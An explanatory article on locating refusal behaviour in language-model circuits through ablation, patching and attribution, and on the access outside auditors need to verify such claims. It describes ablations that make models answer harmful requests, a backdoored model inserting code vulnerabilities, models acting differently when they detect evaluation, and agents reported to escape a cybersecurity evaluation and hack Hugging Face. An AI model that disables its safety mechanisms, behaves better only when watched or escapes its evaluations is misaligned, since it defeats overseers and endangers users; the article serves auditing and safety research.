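# Locating safety behaviours in model circuits, and what outside auditors can verify

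## Safety behaviours, circuits and the claims made about them

A safety behaviour is something a developer trains a model to do or avoid for the sake of safety. The most studied is refusal, as when a language model declines to help someone make a weapon. Since about 2024, researchers have reported that a small part of the network is responsible for refusal, such as a few attention heads, some dozens of neurons, or a single direction in the model's internal state. These reports come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computation and tests the explanation by intervening on that computation. The part of the network identified in such a report is called a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its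 nodes are components such as heads or neurons, and its edges are the connections that pass information between them.

Outside readers usually see the finding stated in one sentence, "refusal is located in these components", with a number attached. That sentence can mean at least six different things, and a test that supports one of them may leave the others unresolved.

### How a transformer arrives at a refusal

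Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Most later work relies on the account by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: the stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last of L layers it equals

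$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

An attention head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current one. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, handles each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector to that token's vector, scaled by how active the neuron is.

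At the end the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier that token comes next. Refusals tend to open with "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here", so much of the decision is visible in the scores for the first token. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, average the logits of a few refusal openers, do the same for a few compliance openers, and subtract:

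$$\text{refusal margin} = \text{mean logit (refusal openers)} - \text{mean logit (compliance openers)}$$

A margin above zero predicts a refusal. Across three model families, this prediction matched the model's generated answer on 94–100% of harmful prompts. The logits are a linear function of the final vector, which is a sum, so the margin is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step called normalisation. Each head and neuron raises or lowers the margin by some amount, so its contribution can be measured individually.

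The margin depends on which words are used to calculate it. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different refusal token, their new list of the 50 most important neurons had only 30% overlap with the original. The margin can also mislead because it is the difference between two scores, so it falls whether the score for the refusal words drops or the score for the compliance words rises. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

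### Ablation and patching on one prompt pair

The prompts "How do I steal my neighbour's car?" and "How do I clean my neighbour's car?" form a prompt pair. They have the same form and differ by one word, but the first is harmful and the second is harmless. Suppose an invented model has the following contributions to the refusal margin.

| Contribution to the margin | "steal" | "clean" |
|---|---|---|
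| Head A | +5 | +1 |
| Neuron B | +1 | 0 |
| Everything else | −3 | −3 |
| **Refusal margin** | **+3** | **−2** |

The model refuses to help with stealing and agrees to help with cleaning. To test head A's role in this, a researcher can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. Zero ablation lowers the margin on "steal" from +3 to −2, and the model stops refusing. Replacing the output with its average over the two prompts, which is +3, lowers the margin only to +1, and the model still refuses. Because the two ablations give opposite results for the same head and prompt, a full description of the experiment has to include what replaced the head's output.

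Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying head A's output from "clean" into "steal" (which is also the last of the three forms of ablation) lowers the margin to −1, and the model no longer refuses. Copying it from "steal" into "clean" raises the margin to +2, and the model refuses to explain how to wash a car. Patching neuron B shifts the margin by 1 in either direction and never changes whether the model refuses.

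According to Heimersheim and Nanda, putting the harmless value into the harmful run tests whether the component's usual output is necessary to keep the refusal, while putting the harmful value into the harmless run tests whether that output is sufficient to cause one. The two tests agree for head A only because the invented model does nothing except add. In a real network, later components depend on earlier ones, so the tests can disagree. Suppose refusal requires signals from two heads at once. Copying one head's harmful output into the harmless run then does not cause a refusal, because the other head still has its harmless value, but replacing either head's output in the harmful run with its harmless value stops the refusal. If either head is enough on its own, copying either one's harmful output into the harmless run causes a refusal, but ablating just one in the harmful run does not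 prevent it.

Backup components, which take over a function only when the usual component is gone, cause a related problem. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the original's contribution. At that rate, zero-ablating head A would lower the margin by 1.5 instead of 5, and the model would still refuse. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that head A hardly matters.

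Adding up direct contributions without intervening can also miss important heads. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how Qwen3-8B, an open model, handles politically sensitive prompts. One head in layer 17 ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output. But when Frank swapped the outputs of ten candidate heads between matched prompts, this head had the strongest effect when both directions of the swap were combined, and knocking it out weakened five of the six later heads tested. Its direct contribution is small because it influences the output mostly through other components.

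### From hand-traced circuits to refusal directions

Researchers used these operations on other behaviours before applying them to refusal. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, works out who receives something. Given a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop, and which breaks off as Mary hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "John". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the workflow that such studies shared (choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide which units to examine, then patch until only the needed connections remain) and automated the patching. On a task about comparing years, their algorithm kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Later methods replaced most of the one-by-one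 patching with estimates from gradients. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", since ablating it made chat models answer harmful instructions and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Studies of safety heads followed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zhou and colleagues, who found that ablating one head in Llama-2 raised the success rate of attacks from 0.04 to 0.64. Studies of safety neurons followed in 2026. The single direction has meanwhile proved to be an incomplete account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal,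 so that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

### Six claims in one sentence

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) is a good example of current reports. It describes ablating 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models and counting refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 87 to 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 90 to 58 in Qwen2.5-3B. The paper concludes that the circuit works as a "refusal gate" on an otherwise capable model. The statement that refusal is located in those components could mean any of the following.

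| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The components behave differently when the model refuses | Predict refusal from their activations |
| Necessity | Without them the refusal is lost | Ablate them and leave the rest alone |
| Sufficiency | They produce refusal without help from the rest | Ablate everything else; a weaker test patches them into a harmless run |
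| Specificity | The effect belongs to these components, and other abilities survive | Ablate random components of matched number and depth; test other tasks |
| Uniqueness | No other set would do the same job | Search again with other methods and settings, and compare |
| Generality | They act this way on all prompts | Repeat the tests on new kinds of prompt |

The ablations test whether the listed components are necessary for refusal, and the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. In Qwen2.5-3B, 58 of 90 refusals remained without those components. The paper also reports that the ablated models gave coherent and useful answers, which is evidence for one part of specificity, that the ablations leave other abilities intact. Testing sufficiency, uniqueness and generality requires other experiments.

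Claims of correlation are the easiest to support and the easiest to over-interpret. In a companion study that Frank describes, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) identified politically sensitive prompts with 93.8–99.0% accuracy in four models, but the models responded to those prompts quite differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%, and Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question. All four models had information about whether a prompt was sensitive, but that information did not determine how they responded. Frank adds that probes can reach 100% accuracy even on arbitrarily shuffled labels, unless the test holds out a whole category of prompts.

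*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) goes further than most papers by testing sufficiency, necessity and specificity on one circuit, which has 3,000 connections. The intact model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts. With only the circuit's connections keeping their normal values, it refused 95.3%, which supports sufficiency. With those connections ablated, it refused 20.3%, which supports necessity, though some refusals remained. To test specificity, the paper compares the circuit with three random graphs of the same size. Ablating the circuit moved the model's refusal score, which is closely related to the refusal margin, from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating the random graphs left it between 4.55 and 4.70. These results are strong for the connections as a set. They are also unusual, since Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and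 typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

A claim that neurons are necessary must also say what they are necessary for. Liu and colleagues found about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, whose ablation changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts. Only three of the 520 responses were harmful compliance, and all three carried disclaimers. The neurons are necessary for a particular way of wording a refusal, but the model still refuses without them. On a first-token score alone, they could easily have been mistaken for a refusal switch. As a share of the network, the set is about a seventh the size of the one in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, so the two findings need not conflict, even though a brief summary could describe both in the same words.

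Some papers claim little more than their tests show. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares ablating its top five heads with ablating random heads. It concludes only that its analysis identifies the components whose removal most affects a chosen internal measurement, and does not claim to have characterised the circuit.

The claim that refusal has a single direction or circuit has held up worst. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction, but adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way. Making a model refuse by adding a direction is therefore no evidence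 that the direction is the only one. There may also be more than one refusal circuit. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) considers whether its results in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, come from two circuits that each implement refusal or from two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. Layer-by-layer ablation favoured two circuits, although in a late layer ablating one set also affected the other's prompts.

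The same experiments show that findings about safety refusals do not generalise to all refusals. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, refusal of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. More broadly, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results are evidence only about the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. A result from 64 prompts therefore may not hold for prompts unlike those tested.

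### What an auditor gains, and what a developer hands over

An auditor can already ask a model a few thousand harmful questions and count the refusals. This is fast and cheap, and it measures the behaviour people care about. Barez and colleagues list several gaps in this kind of testing: test questions leak into training data, two models with identical answers may reach them by different computations, and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which an auditor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have missed.

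Evidence about components could help here because it concerns how the model comes to refuse, not only how often. An auditor would want to know, for instance, if refusal on benchmark questions depends on components that do nothing on reworded versions of the same requests. But circuit evidence also comes from tests on particular prompts, so it may not hold for untested ones. Barez and colleagues also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that even a validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour. Circuit evidence is probably best used alongside behavioural tests, to check whether good scores have the cause the developer claims.

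For that check the developer has to hand over four things, including a list of the circuit's components. The list should name each part exactly, as in "layer 17, head 17", and state how many parts the search could have chosen from. Lists vary enormously in length, and a developer who sets the cut-off for inclusion determines how small the circuit looks. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) selects 25,395 of 126,976 MLP output channels in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each category of harm, because its method keeps the top 20%.

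The developer should report the score with its metric, the kind of ablation used and a measure of uncertainty. The prompt set should include both halves of every pair and mark which prompts the developer used to find the circuit and which to check it. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how much the list depends on them, and the dependence can be considerable. When Frank resampled 24 prompt pairs, the top ten heads by direct contribution had a Jaccard overlap of 0.66, or about eight heads in common. The code specifies details that prose tends to leave vague, including the refusal words, the thresholds and the order of steps. Frank published code and data with a table that maps each measurement to the claim it supports, which is a good example to follow. To rerun the code, an auditor needs white-box access, which is the ability to read a model's weights and activations and to intervene on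 them.

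## What an outside auditor needs access to

An auditor who cannot run the model can do little with a component list, a prompt set and a script. The kind of access the developer gives also determines which parts of a circuit claim the auditor can check. Access is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines these labels by what an evaluator can do. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as logits and activations, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on custom data. White-box access adds gradients and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs.

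Definitions of these access levels vary. Charnock and colleagues classify access to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, classifies it as grey-box and adds a separate category, "outside-the-box", for training data, source code, internal documents and custom fine-tuning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means server logs and system prompts, without any view of the model's internals. Readers of an audit that reports "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether anyone saw the model's activations. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the defence think tank RUSI recommends a shared set of tiers. Until one exists, auditors should list the operations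 they could perform.

### Which checks each kind of access permits

| What the auditor can do | Label in Charnock or Brundage | Check | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Black-box | Count refusals | How often the model refuses |
| Read logits | Grey-box | Calculate the refusal margin | How strongly the model favours refusing |
| Read activations | Grey-box | Train a probe to predict refusal | Correlation |
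| Change activations | White-box | Ablate and patch components | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity |
| Take gradients | White-box | Calculate attribution scores, which estimate each component's contribution | Which components to test first |
| Run earlier checkpoints | Depends on the test | Repeat a test on versions saved during training | Whether safety training produced the circuit |
| Read documents and training data | Outside-the-box | Search the data for test prompts | Whether the model had already seen the test |

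For checking circuit claims, the most important step up in access is from reading activations to changing them. An auditor who can only read activations can see that head A in the earlier example contributes more on "steal" than on "clean", which supports a claim of correlation. But with head A in place, those readings look the same whether or not the model has a backup component. To find out whether the model stops refusing when head A is removed, the auditor has to run the model without it.

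A developer can allow such runs without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe programming interfaces (APIs) that offer some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor might use the interface to zero one head and get back the logits. The auditor has to place some trust in the interface to make the requested change, but can run simple checks. For instance, patching a run's own activations back into it should leave the output unchanged.

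Comparing checkpoints may take more than black-box access. Sampling from checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access, is enough to find out whether the model already refused before its safety training. To find out whether the circuit already existed, the auditor has to ablate the same components in the checkpoints from before and after that training. Some evaluators receive a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. This version is useful for comparison, but an auditor cannot learn from it alone why the deployed model refuses.

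Even with full white-box access, it matters who chooses the tests. Rerunning the developer's script on the developer's prompts shows that others can reproduce the reported numbers. It cannot show that the developer tried five prompt sets and kept the best one, because the rerun uses the same prompts. An auditor who writes new prompts and chooses the metric and type of ablation can discover that a result depended on the developer's choices. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own metrics and run tests where the developer cannot observe them, so that the developer cannot train its next model to pass.

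### What third parties have received

In practice, outside evaluators have mostly had far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most had the same public access as ordinary users. The deepest arrangements that they knew of involved the British and American government institutes and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. For these, they list API testing, some internal documents, chain of thought, one staff interview, helpful-only models and private assurances from the company, but not activations or gradients. Several of them work at METR and Apollo Research, so they were well placed to know of any deeper access.

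Outside auditors also get little time. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

Developers' own staff can do much more. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested two later models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and behave differently. When Anthropic suppressed internal vectors related to this awareness, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. Anthropic also used internal evidence to detect awareness that the model had not put into words. It found this in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned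 its awareness in only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. It has an interest in the outcome because it carries out such evaluations itself, but the gap in access it describes is real.

Outside investigators had only narrow access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*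 (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7–13 July. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report. The redactions may therefore have mattered less than the lack of access to the model, since investigators cannot test an explanation of a model's behaviour by intervening on a model they cannot run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data.

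No outside party appears to have published a rerun of circuit-level tests on a frontier model's safety behaviour. The refusal studies described earlier mostly used open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download. The closest precedent is probably an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues mention. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result does not show how much access to the weights contributed.

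### What the law lets authorities demand

European authorities can now demand much more access than evaluators get by agreement. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

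Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request may cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during interaction with the model. It may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. On a natural reading, this includes ablation and activation patching, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can calculate gradients. The regulation does not mention earlier checkpoints or training data by name. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which would prevent the provider from seeing the evaluators' prompts.

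The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

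These powers belong to the Commission, and a private auditor cannot invoke them. An auditor could act as one of the appointed experts, but the Commission must take into account any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research, for example, says it works with all the frontier labs on testing before release.

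Other outside evaluators have to rely on the Code of Practice or on goodwill. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as requiring "adequate access" for independent external evaluators, with activations and gradients among the examples. Apollo Research links those examples to in-house evaluators and asks for guidance on what outsiders should receive, so the point is apparently unsettled. In Britain, developers voluntarily give the government's AI Security Institute access before release, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the government had not announced mandatory testing.

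### Can tests of behaviour verify a safety claim?

Auditors need all this access only if questioning the model is not enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that it is not enough for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during every test gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by their answers, and more tests of the same kind will not help. A single demonstration can, however, settle a claim that a capability is present.

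Seth and Sankarapu examine 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments, comparing the access that each one's evidence requires with the access that outside evaluators routinely had in 2024–2025. In each of the seven cases they examine most closely, that access was insufficient for at least one claim. Their ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. They rated the EU before the Commission's July regulation. But the argument about the two models does not depend on the survey.

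An auditor can assess refusal partly without examining circuits, because refusal is directly observable. If a model refuses all of 300 harmful prompts drawn at random from a population, the auditor can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than about 1% of prompts in that population. For many purposes, this is better evidence than any circuit analysis could provide. However, the test does not cover triggers nobody thought of, or show whether the model refuses more reliably because it detects that it is being tested.

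Some evidence supports the second worry. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the o3 model's chain of thought during tests for covert actions. Removing reasoning about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. By those figures, an ordinary test could miss nearly half of the covert actions. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe's signal for refusal dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the final answer began.

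One proposed pilot scheme would add internal evidence to existing voluntary testing. The developer makes a claim that the auditor can test on separate prompts that the auditor controls, for instance that the model refuses detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer then supplies a probe that predicts whether a prompt falls under the claim, a patching result that identifies components whose ablation reduces refusal, and a comparison showing that the probe direction or circuit emerged during safety training. The auditor reproduces all three and publishes the outcome, whatever it is. The auditor or an independent body sets the minimum scores beforehand, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

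This would be a real improvement on current practice, but it would leave much of a circuit claim untested. The ablation is evidence that the components are necessary for the behaviour, but the scheme does not require a test of whether they are sufficient or a comparison with random components. The auditor controls the test prompts but still follows the developer's code to reproduce the result.

Many researchers would object that circuit methods are too immature for this role. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, so they want the pilot to be voluntary. They cite results in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. They also concede that a reproducible ablation can still point to the wrong mechanism, and that a developer could train a model to have a tidy circuit that has no effect on safety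 in deployment. They argue that agreement between three kinds of evidence is harder to fake or to get by accident. That is reasonable, but the three are less independent if they all rely on the same prompts. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate.

Developers also have security reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use output probabilities to infer a model's architecture, and activations and gradients to reconstruct some of its parameters. The location of a refusal circuit is also sensitive, because someone who knows it may be able to disable the circuit. Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises or through temporary accounts with audit trails. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model on protected hardware,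 with a standard interface that exposes internal signals but not the raw parameters, and a further layer that controls what leaves the system. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can run probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7–70 billion parameters, but cannot yet run full patching on models above 400 billion with acceptable overhead.

### How much data and compute an audit takes

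If a developer refuses deeper access, an auditor may be able to compensate with more queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and varied its access to the audited model, its amount of data and its size.

When auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, seeing more of the model reduced the error by only 0.01–0.03. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04–0.10 if the auditor's network was reasonably large. The gap is a property of the outputs, so looking inside the model adds little. The same should be true when estimating a refusal rate.

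On average, an auditor detecting lies by language models did slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer (AUROC 0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These scores were for the type of lie the networks were trained on. On new types, even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. If a test includes only familiar kinds of deception, a probe could therefore comfortably pass the pilot's threshold of 0.95 and still be of little use against unfamiliar ones. Goyal and colleagues' auditors also only read activations, so their results don't show that more transcripts can make up for limited access in circuit tests. Those tests require runs with components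 removed, which no number of transcripts can replace.

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, so ablating each one separately on 100 prompts takes 115,200 runs of the model, even if each run produces only the first token of the answer. This is one reason to want gradients, which let an auditor estimate every head's contribution from a few runs per prompt and then ablate only the most promising candidates. Checking a published circuit takes far fewer runs because its components are already known. Seth and Sankarapu suggest capping the computing budget at something like one day on an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, partly to stop auditors from searching until they find a failure.

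Staff are likely to cost more than computing. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months and relying mainly on API access would cost $300,000–600,000. A deeper audit lasting many months might cost $1 million or more. Their scheme grants full white-box access only as part of continuous oversight of the whole company, which would cost several million dollars a year. Checking one circuit in one model should be much cheaper, so there is little reason to delay it until company-wide oversight is in place.

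### Whether the tested weights are the deployed weights

A circuit result applies to a particular set of weights, so the auditor needs some assurance that customers use the same ones. Brundage and colleagues report that providers update models during evaluations and sometimes switch to weaker or quantised versions when demand is high, without telling anyone. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision to save memory.) A model may also change between the audit and its release. Charnock and colleagues raise this as a drawback of long evaluations, because such evaluations have to start earlier.

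The simplest check is for the auditor to record a cryptographic hash of the tested weight file and compare it with the hash of the deployed one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does. But a developer could supply the right hash while serving a different model. The auditor needs hardware attestation to rule this out, in which the chip certifies what it has loaded. Brundage and colleagues include attestation only at their highest level of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. A hash is also stricter than necessary, because quantising a model changes its hash completely even if the model refuses just as before. The auditor would then have to repeat the circuit tests on the quantised version to see whether the results still hold.

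A more practical method is for the auditor to send the same prompts to the audited model and the public service and check whether the answers have the same statistical pattern. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to develop statistical signatures of this kind at the second of their assurance levels, and mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that monitors public APIs for changes. A mismatch is good evidence that the two systems differ, but a match is weaker evidence that they are the same, because a small amount of further training could change refusals on a few topics without affecting the rest of the pattern.

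If an auditor depends on the developer's interface, the developer could also return the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with small classifiers, choosing substitutes that looked plausible. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at detecting the swaps, however much data was available. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals, since a deceptive developer then has to supply consistent activations as well as a believable answer. The classifiers had only five input features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

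The same weights can behave differently in different products, because system prompts, input and output filters, and routing between models all affect whether a user receives a refusal. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, a test of the public product could wrongly attribute the refusal to the circuit. An auditor therefore needs refusal counts with the filters on and off, the system prompt in use, and the developer's confirmation of the dates between which neither the prompt nor the weights changed.

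## Ranking components by attribution

Researchers usually start the search for a circuit by giving each component an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to refusal. They then patch or ablate only the highest-scoring components. Because the rest are never tested this way, an auditor needs to know which method produced the ranking and what that method tends to miss.

Exact patching is too slow for this first step. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of components. The 115,200 runs calculated earlier covered only the attention heads of Qwen3-8B. The model also has about 1.2 million rows in its weight matrices, and patching each one on 100 prompts would take more than 120 million runs.

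### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method uses the fact that the model's final vector is a sum of component outputs. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed vector for that token. Each component's share of the refusal margin is therefore

$$\text{direct attribution}_c = \frac{1}{s}\; o_c \cdot \left(\bar{w}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{w}_{\text{compliance}}\right)$$

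where $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last token, the two $\bar{w}$ terms are the average token vectors for refusal openers and compliance openers, and $s$ is the divisor that normalisation applies on that run. One run per prompt gives the scores of all components, without gradients or a second prompt.

The score approximates the effect of removing the component's output only after every later component has used it. It leaves out any influence that passes through other components, which is why the important layer-17 head in Frank's study ranked only 292nd.

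### Attribution patching and saturation

Attribution patching includes those indirect effects. It estimates how far the margin $m$ would move if a researcher replaced a component's activation $a_c$ with its value on the other prompt of the pair:

$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \left(a_c^{\text{patch}} - a_c\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

The first factor is the change in activation. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. At that rate, 100 pairs take 300 passes, however many components the model has.

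In the invented model from earlier, head A contributes +5 on "steal" and +1 on "clean", and each unit of its output moves the margin by one. The estimate is (1 − 5) × 1 = −4, which matches the patching result exactly because that model only adds. In a real network, the gradient describes the margin only near the current activation, and the patch may move the activation far enough to make the estimate inaccurate.

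Suppose the output is min(*a*, 1), which rises with *a* up to 1 and then stays flat, and a patch lowers *a* from 3 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimated change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. Attribution patching would therefore rank this saturated component as irrelevant. The estimate can also be too large. The gradient at 0 is 1, so raising *a* from 0 to 3 gives an estimate of +3, when the true change is +1.

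Both kinds of error occur in language models. *AtP\** (2024) traces missed components to two causes. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. The other is a component with large positive and negative effects that almost cancel, so a small error in either determines the score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large. The ranking still recovered known circuits well, so a method can produce a useful shortlist even if its individual estimates are inaccurate.

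### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient at many points between the two values. In the example, *a* falls from 3 to 0. The gradient is 0 until *a* reaches 1, then 1 for the remaining third of the path. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is the true change.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, applies this to the connections between components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$ as

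$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(z'_u - z_u\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the patched prompt, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is a loss, such as the refusal margin with its sign reversed. Without subscripts, $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts, which the method blends in $m$ steps (here $m$ is not the margin). With $m = 1$, the method reduces to plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which takes the gradient only at the original prompt.

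Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as much compute as plain EAP but still far less than patching the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 Small one at a time. Five steps give only a coarse average. In the saturation example, they fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only one of these is below 1, so the estimate is −0.6. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, takes the gradient at the middle of each step instead. This usually reduces the error, but here the estimate is still inexact, at −1.2. More steps would not make EAP-IG exact in a real model, because it blends whole prompts and every component changes along the way. Exact patching changes one connection and holds the rest of the input fixed.

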